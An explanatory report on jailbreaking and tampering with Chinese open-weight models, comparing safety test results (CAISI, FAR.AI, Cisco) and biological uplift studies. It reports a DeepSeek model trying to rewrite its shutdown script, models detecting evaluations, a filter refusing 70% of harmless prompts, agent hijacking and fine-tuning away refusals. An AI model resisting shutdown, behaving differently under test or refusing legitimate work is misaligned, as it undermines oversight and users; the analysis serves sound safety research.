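# Jailbreaking of Chinese AI models and the misuse of open-weight models

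## Open weights, refusals and where safeguards sit

Open-weight AI models can be downloaded, run and changed by anyone. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones and train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building weapons or breaking into computers. Since January 2025, researchers have often got these models to answer such requests anyway, either by finding a wording that the model would answer (jailbreaking) or by altering a downloaded copy so that it no longer refused (tampering). How much either matters, and who can do anything about it, depends largely on where a safeguard sits. Safeguards within the model are included in every copy, while those in the service that a company builds around the model are not part of the download.

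### What weights are and how a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units with connections running from one layer to the next. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the largest models have a trillion or more weights. Anyone with the files that store the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and the files contain no list of forbidden topics.

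A model's weights are numbers set during training, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model gets an example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text and has picked up a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but has not been trained when to decline a request.

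Post-training follows pre-training, and much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples can pair a harmful request with a refusal. Human raters also judge the model's replies, and training then rewards the kind they prefer. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. This training makes the model tend to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model usually retains the underlying knowledge, which is partly why more fine-tuning can undo a refusal. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the pre-training text so that the model learns less of it. Trained refusal and missing knowledge are both model-level safeguards, which means they are part of the weights and are included in a download.

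### Open-weight and open source

News reports and the companies themselves often use "open source" loosely to describe these models. For software, open source means that anyone can read, change and share the source code. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code as well as the weights. Lambert (2026) uses this standard in *Open Language Models*, classing DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as open-weight and a few research projects, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2, as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

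There are several levels of access between a secret model and a fully open one. A company can offer a model only through its own app, let other programs send requests to it, or let customers fine-tune it on the company's machines without giving them the weights. When a company releases the weights but not the training data, the missing data is a serious loss for researchers studying how the model came to behave as it does. It hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and change the model. A licence may forbid some uses by contract, but it does not technically prevent them.

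### One request, two routes

Suppose someone wants a message that will trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords, and asks a model to write it.

On a company's own service, a harmful request can meet several obstacles. The company may require an account, so it knows something about who is asking and can ban repeat offenders. An input filter, which is a separate program, can block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it, and if the model answers, an output filter can block the reply before it reaches the user. The company can also keep logs, which its staff can use to notice patterns of abuse later and adjust the filters. All of these except the model's own refusal are system-level safeguards, which only the party running the service controls.

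*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when researchers tested OpenAI's hosted o3-mini in January 2025, a safeguard rejected 44.8% of their inputs, apparently before they reached the model. The safety score for o3-mini in that test therefore partly reflected the filter. DeepSeek's official service has a comparable layer, which the company's paper on its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), calls a "risk control system". The paper gives safety results with and without it.

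If the same person instead downloads the weights and runs them on a private machine, there is no account, filter or log. The only remaining obstacles are the model's refusals and any gaps its training left in its knowledge. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which is useful to a business that wants a safe product. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can trivially switch such a filter off.

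DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 treats the hosted service and the published weights as two separate channels. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the guardrails on the company's servers do not come with the weights, so DeepSeek says it will run tests without guardrails on every model it plans to publish. In a test the week before, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with filters on, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). That experiment concerned a model escaping control rather than a person misusing one, so the percentages don't directly measure misuse such as writing phishing messages, but they show how much one model's results can change with the software around it.

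Many people take a middle route and use a host, a company that runs the model for others as a service. Any company can become a host once the weights are public. The host has user accounts and can keep logs, but it decides whether to add filters, and the developer's filters are absent unless the host rebuilds them. Hosts matter because the biggest models are hard to run at home. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. Mozilla's comparison put the best model that runs on a single server ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that runs on one graphics chip twenty-three points below. Someone who wants to avoid every system-level safeguard therefore usually gives up some capability or pays a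 lot to keep it.

Model-sharing sites, such as the American Hugging Face and the Chinese ModelScope, store weights and distribute copies. Once a copy is on someone's own machine, the site can monitor its use no better than the developer can.

### Jailbreaking and tampering

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It doesn't change the weights, so the model will still refuse the same request when someone asks plainly. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and downloaded models, but on a hosted service the input may also have to get past filters, and the company can respond once it notices. Bengio and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game in which developers update their models against known attacks and attackers keep finding new ones. Those updates don't reach a copy that has already been downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on it today will still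 work in five years.

Tampering changes a model's weights, for instance through further training, and every later answer from that copy comes from the altered model. It requires either the weights or a service that fine-tunes models for customers. Some closed models can therefore be tampered with too, and several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used companies' own fine-tuning services. A company that runs such a service can inspect the training examples and refuse the job, but nobody can do the same when a person has the weights and trains the model themselves.

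The distinction sounds clean, and it mostly is, but some cases need care.

A model may answer a plain question about a harmful subject because the developer's refusal training was thin or did not cover that subject. This is a shortcoming of the model as released, not a jailbreak or tampering, since there was no refusal to get around. The developer could have found it by asking the model such questions. The simplest safety tests do this by sending harmful requests with no disguise and measuring the compliance rate, which is the share of requests that the model answers.

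A model that refuses a plain question but answers a reworded one has been jailbroken in the strict sense. The result depends on the attack as well as the model, so a compliance rate under jailbreaking means little unless the tester also reports how hard the attackers tried.

A modified copy that someone else published is an awkward case, because the model has been tampered with, but not by the user. Anyone can download a version of a well-known model that has already been trained not to refuse from a model-sharing site and make harmful requests directly, without any special skill. One capable person's work can therefore serve any number of others. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Users can't distinguish a modified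 copy from a model that never refused unless they know its history.

Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring review that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. It also found that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and republish other people's models now shape much of what ordinary users can run. So a test of the developer's original release may not describe the copy on a given machine.

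### The Chinese model families

Four developers appear repeatedly in research on these models. Lambert describes how their licences differ, and the terms are mostly commercial.

| Developer | Family | Some open-weight releases | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), V4 (2026) | MIT: almost any use |
| Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company | Qwen | Qwen3 (April 2025), Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Apache 2.0: almost any use |
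| Moonshot AI (Beijing) | Kimi | K2 (July 2025), K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | For K3, large hosts need a separate agreement |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | GLM | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | MIT for GLM-5.2; GLM-5.3 requires a security review of the very largest companies |

R1 drew the world's attention because it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks and anyone could download it. Webster suggests that Chinese firms have kept publishing their models partly because open release gets a start-up noticed by investors and recruits, and partly because a shortage of advanced chips makes it hard for a company to serve every user from its own machines.

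The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, counting from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Open-weight models seem to lag further in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking but was still six to seven months behind the best closed models.

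Adoption is harder to measure, but every available count suggests that Chinese models are widely used. Alibaba says its Qwen models have been downloaded more than 3 billion times. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* gives Hugging Face's own count for the first seven months of 2026 as about 2.045 billion, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. That count leaves out ModelScope and other sites. It also includes automated requests for the files, so it is a poor guide to the number of people involved. A better measure may be which models developers build on. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports a think tank's finding that 49.3% of the 1,845 models South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 started from a Chinese model, up from 1.2% in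 2023.

Hosted use has grown as well. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many models. According to Mozilla, seven of its ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. These figures exclude people who use a provider directly or run a private copy.

### What a developer gives up on release

Publishing weights differs from launching a service in two ways that no later decision can reverse.

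Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this if the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which has since passed 3 million downloads a month. A model-sharing site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

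The developer also cannot patch or monitor a downloaded copy. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep using it. The developer also receives no record of what people ask, so it may never learn that a fault is being exploited. If researchers find next year that Kimi K3.1 Pro helps with something Moonshot failed to test for, Moonshot can add a filter to its own service, but the copies people downloaded in November will still answer those requests.

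## What jailbreak tests of Chinese models measured and found

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so most of the public evidence on how their models handle harmful requests comes from outsiders. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies could have run other tests in private. The outside testers include a US government centre, an American competitor, security companies, academics and one auditor working alone. Their results range from near-total failure to fairly good resistance, partly because the models differ and the testers measured different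 things.

### Four quantities behind one percentage

Most headlines about these tests give a single percentage, often under the name "attack success rate". Several quantities can go by that name.

The simplest measure is how often a model complies with harmful requests made without a jailbreak, which shows how much the developer's refusal training covers. A low rate is good only if the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score zero. Careful testers therefore also send harmless requests that sound dangerous and count the refusals.

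Compliance rates in jailbreak tests depend on the attack as well as the model, so two testers can correctly report very different rates for the same model.

Detail is the amount of relevant material in the answer. A model can agree to help and then offer only generalities. If the tester records only whether the model refused, that reply counts the same as a full set of instructions.

Most jailbreak tests don't check correctness, meaning whether the instructions would work. Checking it takes experts and sometimes a laboratory. Without that check, a model that gives confident but wrong instructions can look as dangerous as one that gives correct ones.

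In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, a model answers 5 when asked plainly and 80 under a jailbreak. Of those 80 answers, 30 are detailed, and 10 of the detailed ones are correct. A journalist could truthfully report the result as 5%, 80%, 30% or 10%, depending on which answers are counted.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's main tester of AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example of method because it measures whether the model complies separately from how detailed its answers are. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July.

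CAISI wrote 30 single-message hacking requests, which covered planning attacks, developing malicious code, sabotage and evading common defences. It stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in every request because defenders and attackers may ask the same technical questions, and answering one when no purpose is given isn't necessarily wrong. The test therefore can't show how the model responds to people who don't reveal their purpose. In a separate test where the model had to build working exploits, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten tasks.

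CAISI first sent the 30 requests without a jailbreak. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the result for whichever worked best on each model. A real attacker would also try what is available and keep what works. If CAISI had used only one jailbreak, a model could have done well just because its developer happened to train against it.

Other AI models graded the replies and marked which were "fully compliant" with the request. To measure detail, CAISI used a separate rubric for each question, listing keywords that a relevant answer would contain, and calculated the share that appeared in the reply. This measure is rough because a reply can contain all the right words and still be wrong. CAISI says its parallel biology test assesses compliance and detail but not accuracy.

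The testers downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers without adding a filter. They used the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to customers, and reproduced two of the company's published benchmark scores to check that their setup wasn't reducing the model's performance. CAISI acknowledges that results might differ on Z.ai's own service.

GLM-5.2 complied with only a low percentage of the malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak also tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail in its replies. (On biology it was more forthcoming than the American models.)

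CAISI measures detail because a jailbroken model may respond without saying anything useful, but it does not identify why the attack made answers less detailed. One likely explanation is that a jailbreak surrounds the request with other material, and the model uses part of its reply to address that material or answers a vaguer version of the question. The drop could also come partly from how detail was measured. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both conditions, so many of the replies that CAISI scored for keywords were refusals. A model that politely declines a plain request, explaining the problem and offering defensive advice, will use more of the relevant vocabulary than one that refuses a suspicious-looking message briefly. To the extent that this caused the drop, it would be weak evidence of how useful a successful jailbreak would be.

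CAISI calls these results a lower bound because it tested the models only by prompting them, with their trained refusals intact. Anyone who has the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, so misusing GLM-5.2 is at least as easy as the test suggests and probably easier. CAISI also used only 30 public attacks, and a determined person could write a new one.

### What thirty or fifty requests can establish

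Tests of this kind are small, and it's worth working out what a small test can rule out.

A tester who sees a model answer 50 out of 50 requests of a certain kind can say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above about 94%. If the model answers a fixed share *p* of all such requests, the chance that it answers all 50 is *p*⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is 94.2%, and it falls to about half a percent when *p* is 90%.

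The same reasoning applies to a model that never answers. The chance of no answers in 30 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. Zero answers to 30 requests therefore shows only that the true rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. A model that answers once in every eleven or twelve attempts could still pass the test, and a misuser can make far more attempts than that.

This arithmetic assumes the requests are a random sample from a larger population, but a small team writes them. Several may be similar, and the model will tend to answer or refuse similar requests together, so thirty requests can provide only as much information as perhaps fifteen or twenty independent ones. A rate measured on hacking requests also doesn't apply to requests about weapons or fraud.

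Picking the best of many jailbreaks adds a bias in the other direction. If 30 jailbreaks each got answers to 10% of requests on average, a typical one would score 3 on a set of 30 requests. If their results were independent, the highest scorer would more likely than not get 7 or more, which is at least 23%. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and scoring it on another. CAISI describes doing that in its test of agent hijacking, where instructions hidden in something like an email take over a model working for someone else. It doesn't describe such a split for the jailbreak test. If there was none, the bias would have made GLM-5.2 look worse than it was, so it doesn't explain the model's low score under jailbreaking.

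### The tests so far

The first widely reported result came at the end of January 2025, within days of DeepSeek R1's release. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 and got a harmful response to every one. Dyos (2025) reports in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful responses 26% of the time. If o1-preview faced the same 50 prompts, that means 13 harmful responses, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. Even 40% is far below 94%, the low end of R1's range, so the sample was large enough to show that R1 was much easier to jailbreak with those prompts. The researchers scored each prompt only as blocked or not blocked, so the results don't show how good the answers were.

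DeepSeek's own evaluation of R1, published in *Nature* that September, distinguished between the model and the filter on the company's service, which the Cisco headline did not do.

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Wu, Li and Ni, 2025) tested DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with seven kinds of attack across 510 harmful behaviours. The GPT-4 models were more robust overall. DeepSeek was much weaker against attacks that people had written by hand, but it did comparatively well against some attacks in which a program searches for a wording that works. The researchers attribute this pattern to DeepSeek's architecture, which sends each input through only a few specialised parts of the network, whereas they describe GPT-4 as using its whole network every time. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so this explanation is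 a guess, and differences in the two companies' safety training could explain the result just as well.

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025, testing three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. These must come from a different breakdown of the same evaluation, since 94% falls just outside the DeepSeek range. In both sets of figures, the gap is far too big for sampling error to explain.

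CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the results, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to examine the test setup closely, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was considerably more favourable.

By spring 2026, the results for plain requests had changed a great deal. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI, using requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request but answered 98 to 100% when they used jailbreaks. While jailbroken, it also kept nearly all of its normal ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. CAISI saw the opposite with GLM-5.2, so defenders can't count on jailbreaks making a model's answers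 less detailed. The FAR.AI team used DeepSeek's official API, and any filtering the company applied there did not stop them.

V4-Pro would have earned a perfect score from a tester who asked it only plain questions, and a test that August produced a similar result. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) ran a standard, fixed set of adversarial prompts on four models and scored the replies on a scale where lower means more robust. V4-Pro did best with 0.032, although FAR.AI had jailbroken it almost at will. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 0.048, OpenAI's older GPT-4o 0.053 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.203. Developers can train against a fixed, well-known set of prompts, and a good score on one is weak evidence of how a model copes with an attacker who adapts.

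Agarwal's audit is the work of one person, and its most informative part compares Kimi K3 on two hosts. On a third-party host with no filter, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. Through Moonshot's own hosting, the figures were 98% and 70%. Most of the harmless prompts that failed there returned empty replies, which Agarwal attributes to Moonshot's filter, so the Moonshot figures mainly reflect a very indiscriminate filter. The model's step-by-step reasoning was also on in Moonshot's setup and off in the other, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain thousands of empty replies.

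The newest result concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released two months after GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated hacking tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards on. The testers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, and they compared a protected service with a model that anyone can run unprotected. Even so, a bypass rate of 64% or more makes it hard to believe that GLM-5.2's fairly good showing marked a lasting improvement. Because the tests of the two GLM models differed, it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 is weaker than its predecessor or Anthropic's team attacked harder.

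The table sets these results side by side. A dash means that the named source gives no figure.

| Source | Model | How the testers ran it | Plain harmful requests answered | Answered under attack | Effect on the answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyos, on Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | — | — | 50 of 50 | — | o1-preview: 26% |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Downloaded weights | — | 94% | — | American models: 8% |
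| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek's official interface | None | 98–100% | Ability nearly unchanged | — |
| CAISI, July 2026 (hacking) | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights, no filter | Low share | Low share | Less detail | American models, filters on |
| Agarwal, August 2026 | Kimi K3 | Third-party host, no filter | 13.5% not refused | — | — | With Moonshot's filter: 2% not refused |
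| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Simulated hacking tests | — | Safeguards bypassed 64–100% of the time | — | Claude, safeguards on: no success |

All of these tests will understate compliance if models behave more cautiously when they recognise a test, and this effect is hard to measure. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. Agarwal's audit partly conflicts with this. Kimi K3 very often remarked that it was in a test, but V4-Pro did so in only 1% of cases. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The audit also used staged scenarios about the model's own conduct, which give a model more clues that it is being tested than a plain harmful request does.

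### Are Chinese models less safe?

American policy writers often say without qualification that Chinese models have weak safeguards. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls them "consistently weak". Its example is a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The example seems to come from the September 2025 evaluation, which measured such rates under jailbreaking. CNAS doesn't mention the jailbreak, so a reader would naturally assume that the model complied without one.

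The claim also mixes several comparisons: Chinese against American developers, open against closed models, older against newer models, and models without filters against models with them. A typical headline compares a Chinese open-weight model without a filter to an American closed model with one. If the Chinese model does worse, any of those differences could be responsible.

For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and GPT-5.5) as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, including specialised filters for dangerous subjects. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 with nothing added, because that is how they would run on someone's own machine. This setup suits measuring what a misuser would face, but not comparing how well Z.ai and Anthropic train their models to refuse, since part of the American score comes from safeguards outside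 the weights. The January 2025 test of o3-mini had the same problem. To compare the training, a tester would have to switch the American filters off. CAISI had access to versions like that but used them only to measure capabilities, not refusals.

American open-weight models can also run without a filter, so testing them helps separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of its openness. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the announcement gives a single figure of 8% for all the American reference models together. If the jailbreak test included gpt-oss, and TechRepublic's upper figure of 12% covers it, then an American open-weight model resisted attacks that DeepSeek's models almost never resisted. That would be the best available evidence that the gap came from how DeepSeek trained its models rather than from publishing them.

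The security company F5, which sells protection for AI systems, also ranks open and closed models together. In August 2026, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, a security score of 94.65 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 93.18. Both scored higher than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Terra, at 90.56. The Chinese MiniMax M3 scored 89.79, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of these, at 97.62. On F5's other list, gpt-oss-120b scored 86.27, close to the closed GPT-5.4 Nano at 87.48. These are one vendor's scores and the gaps are small, so the exact order shouldn't carry much weight. But the list would be less mixed if open-weight or Chinese models were inevitably poor at resisting attacks.

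Openness does matter in one important way that none of these scores capture. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that safeguards barely hindered its evaluations of recent open-weight models, and that people with the weights can often easily reverse the refusal training that remains. Two models with the same jailbreak score may be equally hard to trick, but if one has public weights, a person can often remove its refusal training instead of tricking it.

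Much of the popular impression of Chinese models goes back to R1, a model from January 2025 that several generations have since replaced. Chinese models have clearly improved at refusing plain requests, as V4-Pro's perfect record shows, but their resistance to jailbreaks has not improved steadily. R1 failed completely and R1-0528 almost completely. A year later, V4-Pro also failed almost completely. GLM-5.2 did much better, but GLM-5.3 did badly in Anthropic's test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

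GLM-5.2 shows a similar improvement in resisting agent hijacking. In 2025, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried in 2026 worked on GLM-5.2, though it was hijacked sooner than the closed American models when an automated system kept generating new attacks. Hijacking is a different problem from jailbreaking because its victim is the model's own user, and a developer that is good at preventing one may still be poor at preventing the other.

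Once differences other than country are set aside, there is strong evidence that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones. Three separate teams, using different requests and attacks, got DeepSeek's models to answer at least 94% of the time, and the American models that faced comparable tests did far better. The evidence against Chinese developers in general is weaker. GLM-5.2 mostly refused malicious hacking requests even under public jailbreaks, Qwen3.5 ranked near the top of F5's list, and in Agarwal's fixed test both Chinese models scored better than both American ones. The Chinese models tested so far vary a lot, and the worst of them are much easier to jailbreak than leading American services, but few tests have compared models from the two countries on equal terms.

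### Dangerous requests, language and political censorship

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), which covers American and Chinese models, concludes that measured safety depends on the language, the evaluation method, and whether the model is working with text or images. A compliance rate measured in English may therefore not hold in Chinese, even for a model whose developers mostly speak Chinese.

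Averages across many kinds of safety test are also hard to interpret. The report's project page, *A Safety Report*, gives GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.59% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%. Most of the models did well on a test of refusing harmful requests, but Alibaba's Qwen3-VL got 45% on a test of social bias that counted towards the same kind of average. Someone who saw only a low overall score might think the model would help criminals, when the problem was how it handled stereotypes.

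Political censorship causes a similar confusion. Chinese models also avoid or slant answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, and American reports often list this next to weak safeguards as though the two were one defect. Censorship and safeguards both make a model decline to say something, and rewording the question can get around either. Dyos describes DeepSeek's chatbot changing the subject when asked about Tiananmen, then answering accurately when the question was reworded. Getting that answer is technically a jailbreak, but only the censors would consider it misuse.

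CAISI separately measures political alignment by checking how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model agrees with. When it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Language made a large difference here too, and a tester working only in English would have seen a fairly uncensored model.

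A heavily censored model can still have weak safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested when it published those results, yet it had answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak.

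## Chemical, biological and other weapons instructions

Jailbreak tests mostly count answers, and an answer about weapons doesn't necessarily bring anyone closer to having one. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as search engines, libraries and knowledgeable friends. Most research on uplift concerns biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives one reason, which is that governments can restrain nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, while biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature. There is less evidence on chemical weapons because the main controlled trials have used biology tasks.

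### When an answer becomes uplift

A model that tells someone whether a bacterium or a virus causes a certain dangerous disease provides no uplift, even if the person means harm, because any textbook has the answer.

Someone asks a model for an overview of a twentieth-century state weapons programme, and it condenses what historians have published into two pages. This saves the person several days of reading and might turn up a source they would have missed. The uplift is small for someone willing to do the reading and larger for someone who would have given up.

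A person who already works in a laboratory might ask a model why an experiment keeps failing. They describe what they did and saw, and the model identifies the likely mistake. Search engines are bad at this because the answer depends on the details of one attempt, so people usually ask an experienced colleague. A correct answer may remove an obstacle that would have ended the project, but if the model is wrong, the person may lose weeks and would have done better without it.

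Even a test that scores detail might rate the long overview above the short correction. *BioTIER* (2026), a refusal test for biology, tries to improve on this by sorting questions by level of risk. It also recommends giving different users different levels of access, because broad filters can block legitimate scientific queries.

Uplift also depends on how many other obstacles remain. If a project has five steps and a person has an independent 50% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing is about 3%. Help that raises one step to 90% increases that chance to about 6%, while help that raises all five to 70% increases it to about 17%. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is over which case is closer to the truth.

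### What Chinese models will answer about biology

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biological questions in July 2026. The model answered much more often than the American models, both with and without a public jailbreak, and its replies contained more of the relevant detail. It answered less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. As with hacking, jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed.

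Nobody scored whether the answers were correct, so the results measure GLM-5.2's willingness to discuss the subject and provide little evidence about uplift. CAISI's hacking requests all stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it describes the biology questions only as sensitive, and a legitimate researcher might well ask some of them. The American models' lower rate may partly reflect their filters, which can also block such researchers.

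Vallance (2026) reported in the BBC article *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* that the security company Mindgard had jailbroken Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm into explaining how to make biological weapons. Mindgard's founder said that after the jailbreak, the model would discuss any topic and produce further harmful suggestions unprompted. Moonshot began an internal review and said it welcomed outside input. The finding shows that the safeguards failed, but it does not establish whether the instructions would work.

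### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Testing a model as released will underestimate what someone with the weights could do. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers therefore asked how capable a determined attacker could make the model in biology and hacking, and whether the result would go beyond what people could already get elsewhere. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers took the role of that attacker and trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology tasks while using a web browser.

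The study compared its results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. o3 served as a ceiling because OpenAI had judged it to be below the "High" level of its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could find otherwise.

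Removing the refusals was easy, and the altered copy refused almost nothing while keeping its general abilities. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the copy trained for biology scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. It answered written questions very well, but even with the extra training it did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The altered gpt-oss mostly had a small lead over the Chinese models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of R1-0528 on another and statistically indistinguishable from all three on a third. It clearly beat them only on a test of troubleshooting. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, in which the altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*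 (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High. OpenAI then released the model.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it was unusually open about the study's weaknesses. Most importantly, the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same extra training as gpt-oss. That probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the case that releasing it added little. The researchers also never established the worst case for DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, whose weights the same attacker could have downloaded and trained. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for weapons work.

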